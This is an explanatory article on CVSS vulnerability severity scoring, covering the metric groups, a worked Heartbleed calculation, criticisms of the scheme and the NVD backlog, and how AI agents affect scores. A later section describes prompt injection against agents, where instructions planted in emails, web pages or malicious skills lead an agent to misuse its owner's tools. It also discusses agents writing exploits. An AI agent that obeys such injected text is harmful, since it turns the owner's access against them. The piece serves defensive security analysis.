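# Vulnerability severity scoring when the attacker or the exploited component is an AI agent

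## How vulnerability scores work, and where AI agents enter

Vulnerability severity scoring rates flaws in software and hardware by how easily an attacker could use them and how much harm would follow. The usual scheme is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that helps computer security incident response teams, owns the scheme and released version 4.0 in November 2023. Security teams use the scores to decide which flaws to repair first, since they rarely have time to repair them all.

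A vulnerability's severity score depends partly on how hard the attack is and whether someone on the victim's side has to click or open something. Scorers may also note whether attackers can automate the attack, but this doesn't change the score. AI agents can affect all of these judgements, because an agent can now carry out an attack or be the component that an attacker tricks.

### Flaws, exploits and the people who score them

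A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something a system's owner did not mean to allow, such as read other people's data or run commands on the machine. An exploit is code or a series of steps that uses the flaw. The CVE Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, called a CVE, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Each CVE contains a year and a serial number. CVE-2014-0160, for example, is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory. CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 are recent flaws in the web programming language PHP that let an attacker run code remotely. Both have a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.2, according to Hadrian's *php2shell*. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that emergency fixes were on the way after word of the flaws leaked.

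According to Digital Matters' *How to Read a CVSS Score* (2026), the first score usually comes from the vendor or from a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also publishes assessments, which rate only the flaw itself and leave out current threats and any one organisation's setting. When a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, NVD staff assume the worst. Under the rule in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a flaw with no public details gets 10.0.

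Competent scorers can disagree about the same flaw. The security firm Wordfence, which assigned CVE-2026-85097 to a file-upload flaw in a WordPress add-on, scored it 9.8 under the older version 3.1. Patchstack, another security firm, lists it at 10 without explaining the score. As Digital Matters points out, a flaw can reach 10.0 under version 3.1 only if its effects spread past the security boundary of the vulnerable component. If Patchstack used that version, the two firms disagree about where the component ends. That is harder to decide when the component is an AI agent with access to somebody's email.

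The practitioner who writes as anpa1200 says teams that run software commonly take a scanner's list of flaws, sort it by severity score, and work down from the highest.

### The four metric groups

Every CVSS score comes with a vector, a string of abbreviations such as AV:N/AC:L/UI:N that records the assessor's judgement on each metric. The vector determines the score, with no further judgement. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sorts the metrics into base, threat, environmental and supplemental groups.

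The base group describes the flaw itself and has eleven metrics. Five are about the attack and six about the damage.

| Base metric | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | How close to the target the attacker has to be |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, High | Whether the attacker must get past protections built into the target |
| Attack requirements (AT) | None, Present | Whether success depends on conditions of the target's deployment that the attacker does not control |
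| Privileges required (PR) | None, Low, High | What access the attacker must already hold |
| User interaction (UI) | None, Passive, Active | Whether a human other than the attacker must take part |
| Vulnerable system confidentiality (VC) | High, Low, None | How much of the flawed system's information leaks |
| Vulnerable system integrity (VI) | High, Low, None | How far the attacker can alter the flawed system's data |
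| Vulnerable system availability (VA) | High, Low, None | How far the attacker can put the flawed system out of service |
| Subsequent system confidentiality (SC) | High, Low, None | How much information leaks from other systems |
| Subsequent system integrity (SI) | High, Low, None | How far the attacker can alter data on other systems |
| Subsequent system availability (SA) | High, Low, None | How far the attacker can put other systems out of service |

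Attack complexity and attack requirements are easy to confuse. Attack complexity covers obstacles added for security, such as address space randomisation, which shuffles where a program keeps things in memory. Attack requirements cover obstacles that arise incidentally from how the system runs. The standard example is a race condition, where the attack works only if two events occur in the right order, so the attacker may have to try many times.

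The boundary between the vulnerable system and a subsequent system also needs a rule. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and its own set of security policies. A database that serves only one smart speaker counts as part of the speaker, so damage to either is damage to the vulnerable system. Version 3.1 had handled all this with a single metric called Scope, which FIRST dropped because scorers read it in different ways, according to Invicti's *CVSS 4.0 is here. Will it make vulnerability scores more useful?*

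Assessors of the base metrics assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. If the attack works only in one configuration, they assume that the target has it. The result is a reasonable worst case that should hold at any time and in any organisation.

The threat group has one metric, exploit maturity (E), which has three values. Attacked means that attacks have been reported or that ready-made tools for attacking the flaw exist. Proof-of-Concept means that exploit code is public but no attacks are known. Unreported means that there is no sign of public exploit code, attacks or ready-made tools. If no value is set, the score is calculated as if the value were Attacked.

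An organisation uses the environmental group to adjust the score to its own circumstances. It can state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for the affected machine, and it can override any base metric. For example, it might change a flaw that attackers could normally reach over the internet from Network to Adjacent if the machine is on an isolated network. It can also record that people might get hurt.

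Unlike the other metric groups, the supplemental group does not affect the score. It contains Safety, Automatable, Recovery, Value Density, Vulnerability Response Effort and Provider Urgency. Automatable is a yes-or-no judgement on whether attackers can reliably automate an attack from reconnaissance through exploitation. A vendor may leave all six blank, and customers decide how much weight to give them.

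FIRST wants each score labeled with the metric groups it uses: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT for base and threat, CVSS-BE for base and environmental, and CVSS-BTE for all three. Vendors and databases typically publish only CVSS-B.

### From vector to number

In version 3.1, each metric value had its own number, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. Version 4.0 uses expert rankings instead. Base, threat and environmental values can combine in about 15 million ways, too many for anyone to rank, so FIRST's working group grouped combinations of roughly equal severity into 270 classes. Experts compared vectors from the classes, and the group used the comparisons to order the classes from least to most severe and spread them over the scale from 0 to 10. It kept the severity bands in line with version 3: Low is 0.1 to 3.9, Medium 4.0 to 6.9, High 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical 9.0 or above.

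To find a vector's class, the scorer divides its metrics among six equivalence sets, EQ1 to EQ6, and gives each set a level, with 0 as the most severe. The six levels written in a row are called a MacroVector. EQ1, EQ4 and EQ5 have three levels each, and EQ2 has two. EQ3 and EQ6 overlap, and together they allow five combinations, so there are 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 classes. *CVSS v4*, an implementation by CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, assigns a severity band such as High directly from the MacroVector, without a numerical score.

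Heartbleed, for example, scores 7.5 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4.0, according to Invicti. In the 4.0 vector, the attack metrics are `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N`. Of the damage metrics, VC is High and the other five are None. The threat metric, exploit maturity, is set to Attacked.

So anyone on the network can attack without an account, a user's help or special conditions, and there are no protections to defeat. The attacker gets the server's secrets but cannot change anything or shut anything down, and the attack does not directly affect other systems. Such attacks have happened. The table below shows the level of each set. Its last two columns show what the score would be if only that set dropped to the next less severe level. They come from the list of all 270 scores in Debian's *constants4.py*, part of a Python library for computing CVSS scores.

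| Set | Metrics | Heartbleed's level | Score one level down | Gap from 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ1 | AV, PR, UI | 0: all three at their worst | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| EQ2 | AC, AT | 0: both at their worst | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| EQ3 | VC, VI, VA | 1: one High, but not both VC and VI | 8.0, jointly with EQ6 | 0.8 |
| EQ4 | SC, SI, SA | 2: none High | no lower level | none |
| EQ5 | E | 0: Attacked | 7.8 | 1.0 |
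| EQ6 | VC, VI, VA with the organisation's own requirements | 0: High impact where the requirement is High by default | jointly with EQ3 | none |

The MacroVector is therefore 001200, and the list gives it 8.8. That score is for the worst vector in the class, and Heartbleed is slightly less severe, so the score needs a correction. Within EQ3 and EQ6, the nearest worst case has High confidentiality impact, Low integrity impact and High availability impact. Heartbleed has None for integrity, one step down, and None for availability, two steps down. That is three of the eight possible steps in this class, and three eighths of the 0.8 gap is 0.3.

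In EQ1, EQ2 and EQ5 Heartbleed already sits at the top of its level, so each contributes zero. EQ4 has no lower level and drops out. The correction is the mean over the four remaining entries:

(0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0) / 4 = 0.075

Subtracting 0.075 from 8.8 gives 8.725, which rounds to the published 8.7. The code that Debian (2023) distributes follows the same steps. A blank threat metric counts as Attacked, so Heartbleed's CVSS-B and CVSS-BT scores are both 8.7.

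One can run the same procedure with a single judgement changed, to see how much each metric is worth.

| Change to Heartbleed's vector | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.7 | High |
| Attack complexity High | 8.2 | High |
| Attack requirements Present | 8.2 | High |
| Both of these together | 8.2 | High |
| User interaction Passive | 7.1 | High |
| User interaction Active | 6.9 | Medium |
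| Exploit maturity Proof-of-Concept | 7.7 | High |
| Exploit maturity Unreported | 6.6 | Medium |
| Automatable Yes or No | 8.7 | High |

Attack complexity, the metric most obviously related to how hard an attack is, changes the score by half a point here. Adding a second obstacle doesn't change it further, because EQ2 has only two levels. User interaction can change the score by up to 1.8 points and move it into a different severity band. These amounts depend on the rest of the vector. For a flaw like Heartbleed that also gave the attacker full control of the server, the base score would be 9.3, and High attack complexity would lower it only to 9.2. A dispute about user interaction can therefore affect the published score much more than a dispute about complexity.

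### Severity and risk

NVD states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and FIRST makes the same point about the base score in a section heading of its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). Severity is how bad the flaw is in itself, while risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what a particular organisation stands to lose. Heartbleed has the same base score on a bank's login server as on a test machine with nothing in its memory worth stealing, though the risk is greater on the bank's server. FIRST places several relevant factors outside CVSS altogether, including the number of customers affected, the money at stake and legal duties.

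The threat and environmental metrics bring the score closer to risk, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends using them. However, only the organisation that runs the software can assess them, and doing so takes work. A team that sorts vulnerabilities by the CVSS-B scores in advisories is ranking them by worst case.

Three other tools fill parts of the gap:

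- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates how likely exploitation activity is in the next 30 days.
- The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited already.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is for deciding what to do: it leads through decision tables to an action, which in CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* ranges from "defer" to "immediate".

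Automatable has no effect on a CVSS score, but it is one of the inputs to SSVC, so it can still change how fast a team has to act.

### The agent as attacker and the agent as target

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools, such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. It can be the attacker or the exploited component, and each case creates problems for different parts of the scoring system.

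Take first an agent that attacks ordinary software, say a web server with a flaw like Heartbleed. The flaw and the possible damage are what they always were. Only the attacker has changed, and most base metrics describe the target. Attack vector, privileges required and the six impact metrics come through more or less intact. The doubtful ones are those that rest, openly or not, on a picture of what attackers find difficult:

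- **Attack complexity.** A High value lowers the score because built-in protections stand in the way. If agents get past such protections routinely, the discount looks too generous. Against that, FIRST defines the metric by the target's protections and expressly leaves out the time and number of attempts an attack takes.
- **Attack requirements.** Winning a race condition may take many tries, and software does not get bored.
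- **Automatable.** Whether attackers can "reliably automate" an attack depends on the tools they have, so an answer that was right when somebody wrote it down may not stay right.
- **Exploit maturity.** Proof-of-Concept and Unreported bring the score down, and both rest on nobody having seen an attack yet. The faster an agent can write an exploit, the sooner that information goes stale.

CVSS-B already treats every flaw as under attack, so better attackers cannot raise it through exploit maturity. They can only undo reductions that an organisation made to its own scores. EPSS has a related weakness because it estimates future exploitation from past exploitation. CVSS also normally rates one flaw at a time, so a set of modest scores may understate what an agent could do by chaining flaws (using several in sequence).

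In the other case, the agent is the target, typically of prompt injection. The attacker places instructions where the model will read them, such as in an email or on a web page, and the model follows them. The attacker may be a person with no special skill. Scoring is difficult because the target is new and the existing definitions are hard to apply to it.

User Interaction is the clearest example. FIRST defines it by whether a human user other than the attacker must participate. If an agent opens a malicious email for its owner, no human acts at that moment, though a human did set the agent to work. On a vector otherwise like Heartbleed's, choosing None gives a score of 8.7, while choosing Active gives 6.9. Privileges Required is also hard to score, because the attacker may have no privileges while the agent has all those its owner gave it. Security engineers call a program in this position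 a confused deputy, because the attacker tricks it into misusing authority that the attacker lacks.

Low attack complexity means that an attacker "can expect repeatable success", but a language model may act on a piece of text in one run and not in the next. It is also hard to separate the vulnerable system from subsequent systems. An agent's mailbox might be part of the agent, like the smart speaker's database, or a separate system that the agent can reach.

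The impact metrics are less reliable for agents because the damage depends on which tools the agent has, which varies from one installation to the next. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, studied add-ons called skills, which strangers publish and agents install. They ran suspicious skills in a sealed test environment and recorded what the agent did. Confirmed attacks were concentrated in tools that write files, run commands or start other processes. Almost none involved read-only tools, though the agent used them often. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and the researchers tested only skills that scanners had already flagged, so the results don't show how often attacks succeed today. The pattern is still a problem for a base score that is supposed to hold across all installations,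 since the same injected text could do almost no harm through an agent that only reads but serious harm through one that can run commands.

Their study also raises the question of what the vulnerability is. A skill consists partly of plain-language instructions, and some malicious skills contained little or no malicious code for a scanner to find. The weaker detection methods in the comparison missed up to 89% of malicious skills. A CVE identifies a flaw in a product, but when an agent follows a skill's written instructions, the flaw could lie in the model, the program around it, the marketplace that carried the skill or the permissions the owner granted. The vector differs for each.

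## Criticisms of severity scores that predate AI agents

Researchers criticised CVSS long before AI agents could carry out attacks. They objected to its arithmetic, to disagreements among the people who score flaws, and to how poorly the scores predict attacks. By 2024, scores were also arriving late or not at all. AI tools have since made the delays much worse by finding flaws faster than people can assess them.

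### Arithmetic on ordered categories

CVSS metrics take values such as Low and High, which have an order but no fixed distance between them. Finishing places in a race are similar: they tell you who beat whom, but not by how many seconds. Version 3.1 nevertheless gave each value a number and multiplied the numbers. For how easy an attack is, the formula was:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

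Low attack complexity counted as 0.77 and High as 0.44. User interaction counted as 0.85 if the attack didn't require it and 0.62 if it did.

The numbers assigned to each rating can decide which of two flaws ranks higher. If one flaw is hard to exploit but needs no user interaction, and another is easy to exploit but needs a user to click, the hard one gets 0.44 × 0.85 = 0.37 and the easy one gets 0.77 × 0.62 = 0.48, all else being equal. If High complexity were 0.60 and required interaction were 0.40, the hard flaw would rank higher, at 0.51 to 0.31, even though Low complexity would still count for more than High and no interaction for more than required interaction.

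Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2018 that FIRST had given no good reason for the numbers in CVSS and that the formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified" (quoted in Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*). *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) added that the scores ignore context and danger to human life, which matters for medical devices. Some critics had worked on CVSS themselves. In *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017), Manion listed himself as a contributor to CVSS and a member of the FIRST group that maintains it.

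Spring then helped to test the formula. FIRST's group had built it by sorting some real flaws into five severity levels, choosing a range of scores for each level, and fitting an equation to the ranges. The group did not publish the data needed to repeat this. So Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, asked 12 experts from the group to compare 66 vectors, which together cover 90% of the flaws in the NVD. They merged the 12 sets of comparisons by a voting procedure. Many sets of scores would fit the merged comparisons, and the researchers looked for the one closest to the real CVSS scores. It differed from the real scores by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. These figures come from the June 2022 draft, which a final version replaced that November.

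This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the numbers are arbitrary, since the formula does reproduce its maintainers' opinions. But the test was lenient because it measured the distance to the most favourable set of scores. It also doesn't show whether the maintainers are right about which flaws are worse.

Version 4.0 replaced the multiplication with expert rankings, but its correction within each class still does a little arithmetic on categories. The Heartbleed calculation treats the drops from High to Low and from Low to None as equal steps. This matters less than the old weights did, because Heartbleed lost 0.075 points and no flaw in its class could lose more than 0.95. However, the expert rankings give only an order, so a gap of one point has no measured meaning. The same objection applies to AIVSS, a project of the software security foundation OWASP that adds agent-specific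 factors to a CVSS score.

### Disagreement among scorers

People often choose different values for the same flaw, which would make scores unreliable even if the formula were perfect. In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each person scored four flaws from a set of eight under version 3.1.

For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% chose Network as the attack vector and 30% chose Local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that the victim triggers by opening a malicious document, about 60% chose Local and 40% chose Network. FIRST's own examples give Network for Chrome and Local for Acrobat. People were probably unsure because in both cases the malicious material arrives over the internet and then takes effect on the victim's machine.

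The participants also disagreed about Scope, which version 4.0 has since removed, and about user interaction, which it kept. User interaction is awkward to score when an attacker has planted code that runs for every visitor to a web page. In its examples for version 3.1, FIRST rates interaction as Required because the victim has to visit the page, though None seems reasonable because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anybody.

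Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one of their own severity ratings. That figure is the share of people, not of ratings, since each person had scored several flaws. The researchers traced errors more to the metrics than to the scorers' experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% had never read.

The disagreement may be smaller in practice, because participants reported that about ten people usually take part in an assessment, and colleagues can correct one another. The survey also doesn't show how consistently people score attack complexity, which the researchers left out of their analysis because scorers would have needed much longer descriptions of each flaw to judge it. Although 85% of participants found CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

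Professional scorers differ as well. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) sets the NVD's judgements beside those of HiddenLayer, a security firm that reports flaws in machine-learning software. (NIST, the US standards agency, runs the NVD.) The two agreed on 237 of 256 metric values, or 92.6%, across 32 CVEs. That sounds reassuring, but 11 of the 32 CVEs had at least one disagreement, and some of the resulting differences in score were huge:

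| CVE | Score from HiddenLayer's values | Score from the NVD's values | Main reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-24594 | 9.9 (Critical) | 5.4 (Medium) | The NVD saw a need for user interaction and much less damage |
| CVE-2024-27319 | 4.4 (Medium) | 9.1 (Critical) | The NVD lacked details and assumed a network attack, no user interaction and more damage |
| CVE-2024-45853 | 7.1 (High) | 7.5 (High) | The NVD saw no need for user interaction |

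User interaction caused five of the 19 disagreements, more than any other metric. Attack complexity caused none, but both sides rated it Low for 29 of the 32 flaws, so there was little to disagree about.

### Base scores and exploitation

Another objection is that a high base score is a poor predictor of whether attackers will use a flaw. In a 2014 case-control study, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that attackers had left alone. Fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws to fix at random. A public proof-of-concept exploit was a better predictor of exploitation.

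One problem with severity scores is that high scores are common while exploitation is rare. Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* reports that more than half of the roughly 25,000 flaws disclosed in 2022 had a base score of High or Critical. Miravi's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that the security firm VulnCheck found exploitation of only 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, about 1%. If half of all flaws score High or Critical and attackers exploit 1% of the total, they would exploit only 2% of the high-scoring flaws even if they ignored all the others. A team that repairs everything rated High or Critical would then make about fifty repairs for each flaw that is attacked.

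The share of flaws rated Critical has recently fallen by roughly half as the total number of flaws has grown, according to Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). That makes the Critical band more selective, but it doesn't show that attackers prefer the flaws in it.

There is some evidence that attackers prefer high-scoring flaws. The public tracker Zero Day Clock charts which flaws attackers tried against decoy machines, and its chart for the first week of September 2026 lists seven. Five score 9.8, one scores 9.3 and one scores 6.1. The sample is very small, and decoys on the internet mostly catch attacks that work over a network, which tend to score high anyway. Even a strong preference would be compatible with the 2% figure, because attackers ignore so many high-scoring flaws.

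Nobody has an exact count of exploited flaws. For 2025, Google counted 127 and VulnCheck counted 422. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google had counted 141 by the end of August 2026, while monthly disclosures had roughly doubled since January. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate exploited flaws as a share of published ones, partly because the CVE Program has let more organisations issue identifiers, which raises the number published without any change in what attackers do. The 1% figure is therefore rough, but exploitation is clearly rare by any of these counts.

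FIRST replies that the base score was never a forecast. It suggests that organisations add threat and environmental information to the score in stages, and EPSS exists to make forecasts. This is a fair defence of the standard, but the Carnegie Mellon critics also objected to how people use it. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reported that they thought too many organisations were treating base scores as a measure of their own risk. Teams that work through vulnerabilities in order of base score still do this.

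### Late and missing scores

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a slightly lower count from the tracker CVE.ICU, which had 97,664 on the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Both counts are more than double the 2025 total, with weeks of the year still to go.

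FIRST's forecasts of the number of CVEs in 2026 were too low. Its median forecast was 59,427 in February, and it raised the figure to about 66,000 in June, according to Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*. By mid-November, the actual number was already about 50% higher than the June forecast. The forecasters attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, above all the use of AI, rather than to software getting much worse.

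Some of the increase in CVEs comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding records for old flaws, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) explains. A CVE also need not be a real vulnerability. The Linux kernel's developers, the third-largest source of CVEs in 2025, assign identifiers on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug", as Jericho notes in *what do 2025 cve numbers mean an intro* (2026). Somebody still has to look at a record to find out whether it matters, so even the harmless ones add work.

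The NVD used to try to analyse every CVE, but it had fallen behind by early 2024, before the recent surge. NIST (2026) says its staff processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear the backlog. At that pace, they would process about two fifths of the first 100,000 CVEs of 2026 in a year. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

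On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to cover everything. It now gives priority to three groups, which Security Magazine lists:

- flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a US executive order defines it

NIST still gives every other flaw an entry, but labels it "Lowest Priority" and sets no date for analysing it. NIST also set aside the backlog of flaws published before 1 March 2026, which contains none from KEV. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a specific flaw, and NIST admits that its criteria may miss some serious ones. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database.

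NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that issued the CVE has supplied one. Many flaws will therefore have only a score from the vendor or the firm that reported them, with no published second assessment like the one that put CVE-2024-24594 at 5.4 instead of 9.9. A flaw outside the three groups may have no score at all if the issuing organisation didn't supply one.

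Software maintainers face the same flood of reports, and some now use severity to control it. Since 26 October 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have accepted private reports only for High and Critical flaws, Cornelißen writes. Low- and medium-severity flaws must be reported in public. More than 90% of the reports they received in recent years were below High. Public reporting brings in more people to help assess and repair flaws, but a reporter who underrates a flaw may reveal it to attackers before there is a fix.

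### Language models as scorers

If AI tools are producing more reports than people can score, one response is to have AI score them too. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, tried this on more than 31,000 CVEs published since 2019. They gave six language models the text description of each flaw and two worked examples, and asked for the eight base metrics of CVSS version 3.1. They withheld the CVE numbers because, in a trial that included them, the models recalled the published vectors.

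The researchers compared each model with a baseline that always picks the commonest value. GPT-5 did best overall, and these are its results:

| Metric | Baseline accuracy (%) | GPT-5 accuracy (%) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity impact | 37.30 | 78.10 | 40.80 |
| Confidentiality impact | 45.36 | 76.05 | 30.69 |
| Availability impact | 39.65 | 67.95 | 28.30 |
| User interaction | 63.26 | 88.95 | 25.69 |
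| Privileges required | 49.51 | 71.61 | 22.10 |
| Attack vector | 72.65 | 87.96 | 15.31 |
| Scope | 67.84 | 76.68 | 8.84 |
| Attack complexity | 83.85 | 84.66 | 0.81 |

GPT-5 was most accurate on user interaction and attack vector. It barely beat the baseline on attack complexity, where the other five models did worse than the baseline. Combining all six models improved on the best single model by at most about three points, on Scope.

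"Accuracy" here means agreement with the published vector, which is itself somebody's judgement. Human scorers often disagree, so some of the models' errors may be defensible, and a model that matched every published vector would also reproduce the mistakes in them.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. But stronger models may not do much better with the same descriptions, which often leave out the privileges an attacker needs or how the target has to be configured. When these details were missing, the models tended to assume Low complexity and no privileges. The evidence on why they made errors is thin, since it comes partly from asking GPT-4o to explain a small sample of its own. However, longer descriptions did not lead to more accurate scores, so descriptions probably need specific facts more than extra length.

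About 84% of the flaws already had an attack complexity of Low, the most severe value. Even if AI agents made every High rating obsolete, only about 16% of the flaws would get higher scores.

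## Attack complexity and the attacker's skill

AI agents can make High attack complexity ratings obsolete only if those ratings depend on attackers' skill. FIRST defines the metric by the target's protections, so by definition a more skilled attacker doesn't change the rating. In practice, a protection justifies a lower severity score only if it still stops attackers. In tests from spring 2026, standard protections stopped most of the exploits that agents could otherwise write, but the strongest agents got past them in a substantial minority of cases.

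### Definitions in versions 4.0 and 3.1

FIRST defines attack complexity by what an attacker must do to get past "existing built-in security-enhancing conditions". The rating is High if the attacker must defeat a protection such as address space randomisation or data execution prevention, which stops a program from running data as code. It is also High if the attacker must obtain a secret specific to the target, such as an encryption key. Information counts as a secret only if no amount of reconnaissance would reveal it. Getting past a login doesn't count towards attack complexity, because the privileges required metric covers that.

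The Attack Requirements metric covers conditions that "emerge naturally" from how people deploy and run the software. FIRST's examples include race conditions and attacks in which the attacker must get into the network path between the victim and the site the victim is using.

Another difference between the metrics is that an attack "will always fail" if the attacker ignores a protection, but may occasionally work if the attacker ignores an unmet requirement.

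Version 3.1 put all these obstacles into one metric. Under FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, complexity was High when success depended on conditions beyond the attacker's control. The attacker also had to invest "some measurable amount of effort", as quoted in MedCrypt's *Understand the CVSS vulnerability scoring system*. The effort required depends on the attacker, so the old definition left more room for skill than the new one does.

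| Obstacle | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection such as address space randomisation | Attack complexity High | Attack complexity High |
| Secret specific to the target | Attack complexity High | Attack complexity High |
| Race condition | Attack complexity High | Attack requirements Present |
| Position on the victim's network path | Attack complexity High | Attack requirements Present |

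NVD analysts used the version 3.1 Attack Complexity metric as a checklist. For CVE-2021-26734, a flaw in a product from the security firm Zscaler, the vendor chose High and the NVD chose Low. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) explains that the NVD analyst chose Low after finding that the attack did not depend on a race condition, a secret or a position on the network path. Under version 4.0, the same analyst would have to check these conditions under two metrics, Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements.

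The new version also made the metric matter much less. The table compares Heartbleed with an otherwise identical flaw that gives the attacker full control of the server.

| Flaw | Version | Score with Low complexity | Score with High complexity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 3.1 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Heartbleed | 4.0 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Full control | 3.1 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
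| Full control | 4.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 0.1 |

If agents have made the score reduction for High complexity too large, the error is large in version 3.1 scores and small in version 4.0 scores. Version 3.1 is still used for new flaws. Wordfence, for example, used it to score CVE-2026-85097 at 9.8. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, so any error in that score carries over.

### What scorers assume about the attacker

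FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and the target well, so they can't rate attack complexity High just because a flaw is obscure or the code around it is hard to understand. The *User Guide* for version 3.1 already contained similar advice about the target. Defences that one organisation has added, such as custom firewall filters, belong in the environmental metrics.

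FIRST also says that if an exploit works every time, complexity is Low "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". Much of what an AI agent offers a novice is knowledge. It can read a patch, work out which flaw the patch repairs, and explain the surrounding code. The base score already assumes an attacker who knows all that, but it doesn't assume the attacker can build an exploit that gets past the protections.

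Some other schemes do rate the attacker. The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, which many teams use for web applications, estimates the likelihood of an attack by averaging eight factors, each scored from 0 to 9. One factor is the skill of the likely attackers, from 1 for no technical skills to 9 for penetration testing skills. Another is ease of exploitation, where "difficult" scores 3 and "automated tools available" scores 9. If agents gave attackers with some technical skill (3) the abilities of penetration testers (9), and turned a difficult exploit into one a tool can produce, both factors would rise by 6 points. Each increase would add 0.75 to the average, raising the likelihood score by 1.5 points in total, or half the width of the Low, Medium and High bands, which each span about three points.

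Microsoft's older DREAD scheme has a similar factor called exploitability. In its common three-point form, a flaw scores 3 if a novice programmer could carry out the attack quickly, and 1 if the attack requires an extremely skilled person with deep knowledge. A capable agent would raise the scores of many flaws from 1 towards 3. MITRE's *CWSS v1.0*, a scheme for rating weaknesses in software, is closer to CVSS because it accounts for the barriers an attacker must overcome.

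A scheme that rates the skill an attack requires can account for AI, but its scores go out of date as attackers' capabilities change. Under DREAD, one person scoring a flaw in 2023 and another scoring it in 2026 could correctly give it different scores. FIRST wants base scores to stay constant over time, which is hard to reconcile with rating what attackers can currently do.

### The argument that the metric is obsolete

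The case against attack complexity has three steps:

1. A High rating lowered the score because few attackers could write an exploit that got past the protection.
2. AI agents now supply that ability cheaply to many more attackers.
3. A High rating therefore no longer picks out flaws that are less dangerous, and shouldn't lower the score.

Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza, comes close to this view in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026). He expects AI to make exploit development "achievable for threat actors of all skill levels" and writes that "the traditional concept of severity is shifting", but the reason he gives for the shift is that agents can chain minor flaws.

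The skill to write exploits was scarce. According to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, even if a patch is already public. Anthropic says a shortage of reverse engineers was historically the bottleneck in turning patches into exploits.

Scarcity may never have been the reason for the lower score. FIRST rates the Network attack vector as more severe because more people can reach a flaw over the internet than can touch the machine, but it gives no such reason for attack complexity. However, its definition of attack complexity includes conditions meant to "increase exploit engineering complexity", and agents make exploit engineering easier.

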